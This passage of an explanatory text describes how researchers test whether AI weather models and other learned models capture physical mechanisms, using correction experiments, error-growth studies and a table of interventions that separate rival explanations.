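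In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026), researchers gave four models the correct values of one variable partway through a 60-day forecast. Temperature, wind and pressure constrain one another in the real atmosphere, so correcting one should also improve the others. Two general-purpose foundation models spread the correction to other variables sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. The models differed widely, and some need more development before anyone can rely on them for this purpose.

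These responses are stronger evidence than a low forecast error, but they don't all test the same thing. A model could spread a correction from temperature to wind because the two usually occur together in its training data. The hurricane experiment is harder to explain this way, because the training data contain no weather without moisture.

Other tests have found failures. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four models that forecast probabilities. In all four, errors correctly spread from small to large scales, but very small errors grew too slowly at first. This may hardly matter for tomorrow's forecast, because errors in measuring today's weather are much larger. But it would mislead a scientist who used the models to estimate how far ahead nearly perfect measurements would let us predict the weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026)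 asks in its subtitle whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug of accurate models. It cites a study whose title reports that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do.

### Choosing a test

A test is useful when the rival mechanisms predict different results. The table gives three examples. The first uses the orbit of radius 1 from above, and the second uses the chain of 100 cells.

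| Intervention | If this mechanism is right | If this rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| A spacecraft on a circular orbit fires its engine and gains 10% in speed | Gravity: it climbs to a distance of 1.53 | Continuing the old ellipse: it stays at 1 |
| A researcher briefly stimulates the last cell | Input from a chain: the response falls to 37% in 1 second | Self-excitation: this takes 11.3 seconds |
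| The engineer halves her machine's load at noon | Heat balance: the machine starts to cool | Copying yesterday: it warms as usual |

Many changes in test conditions don't distinguish between rival explanations. New starting doses leave the clearance rate in the hybrid drug model as uncertain as before, just as a larger wave fits both rules for a sine. Zang and colleagues used a computer to choose some of their experiments, favouring those in which two trained models disagreed and the response was sensitive to every hidden variable. They didn't need to know the true gates to do this, but the method can't reveal a mistake that both models share if it leads them to agree.

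A change of regime is especially hard for a copying forecaster, because the history contains nothing similar to copy. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing whether models can predict regimes they have not seen and recover unobserved parameters. Durstewitz and colleagues' simulation of a bursting nerve cell was a test of this kind. The engineer could run a similar test by training a forecaster on records from normal operation, then comparing its predictions with the results of a planned run at a load the machine has never carried.
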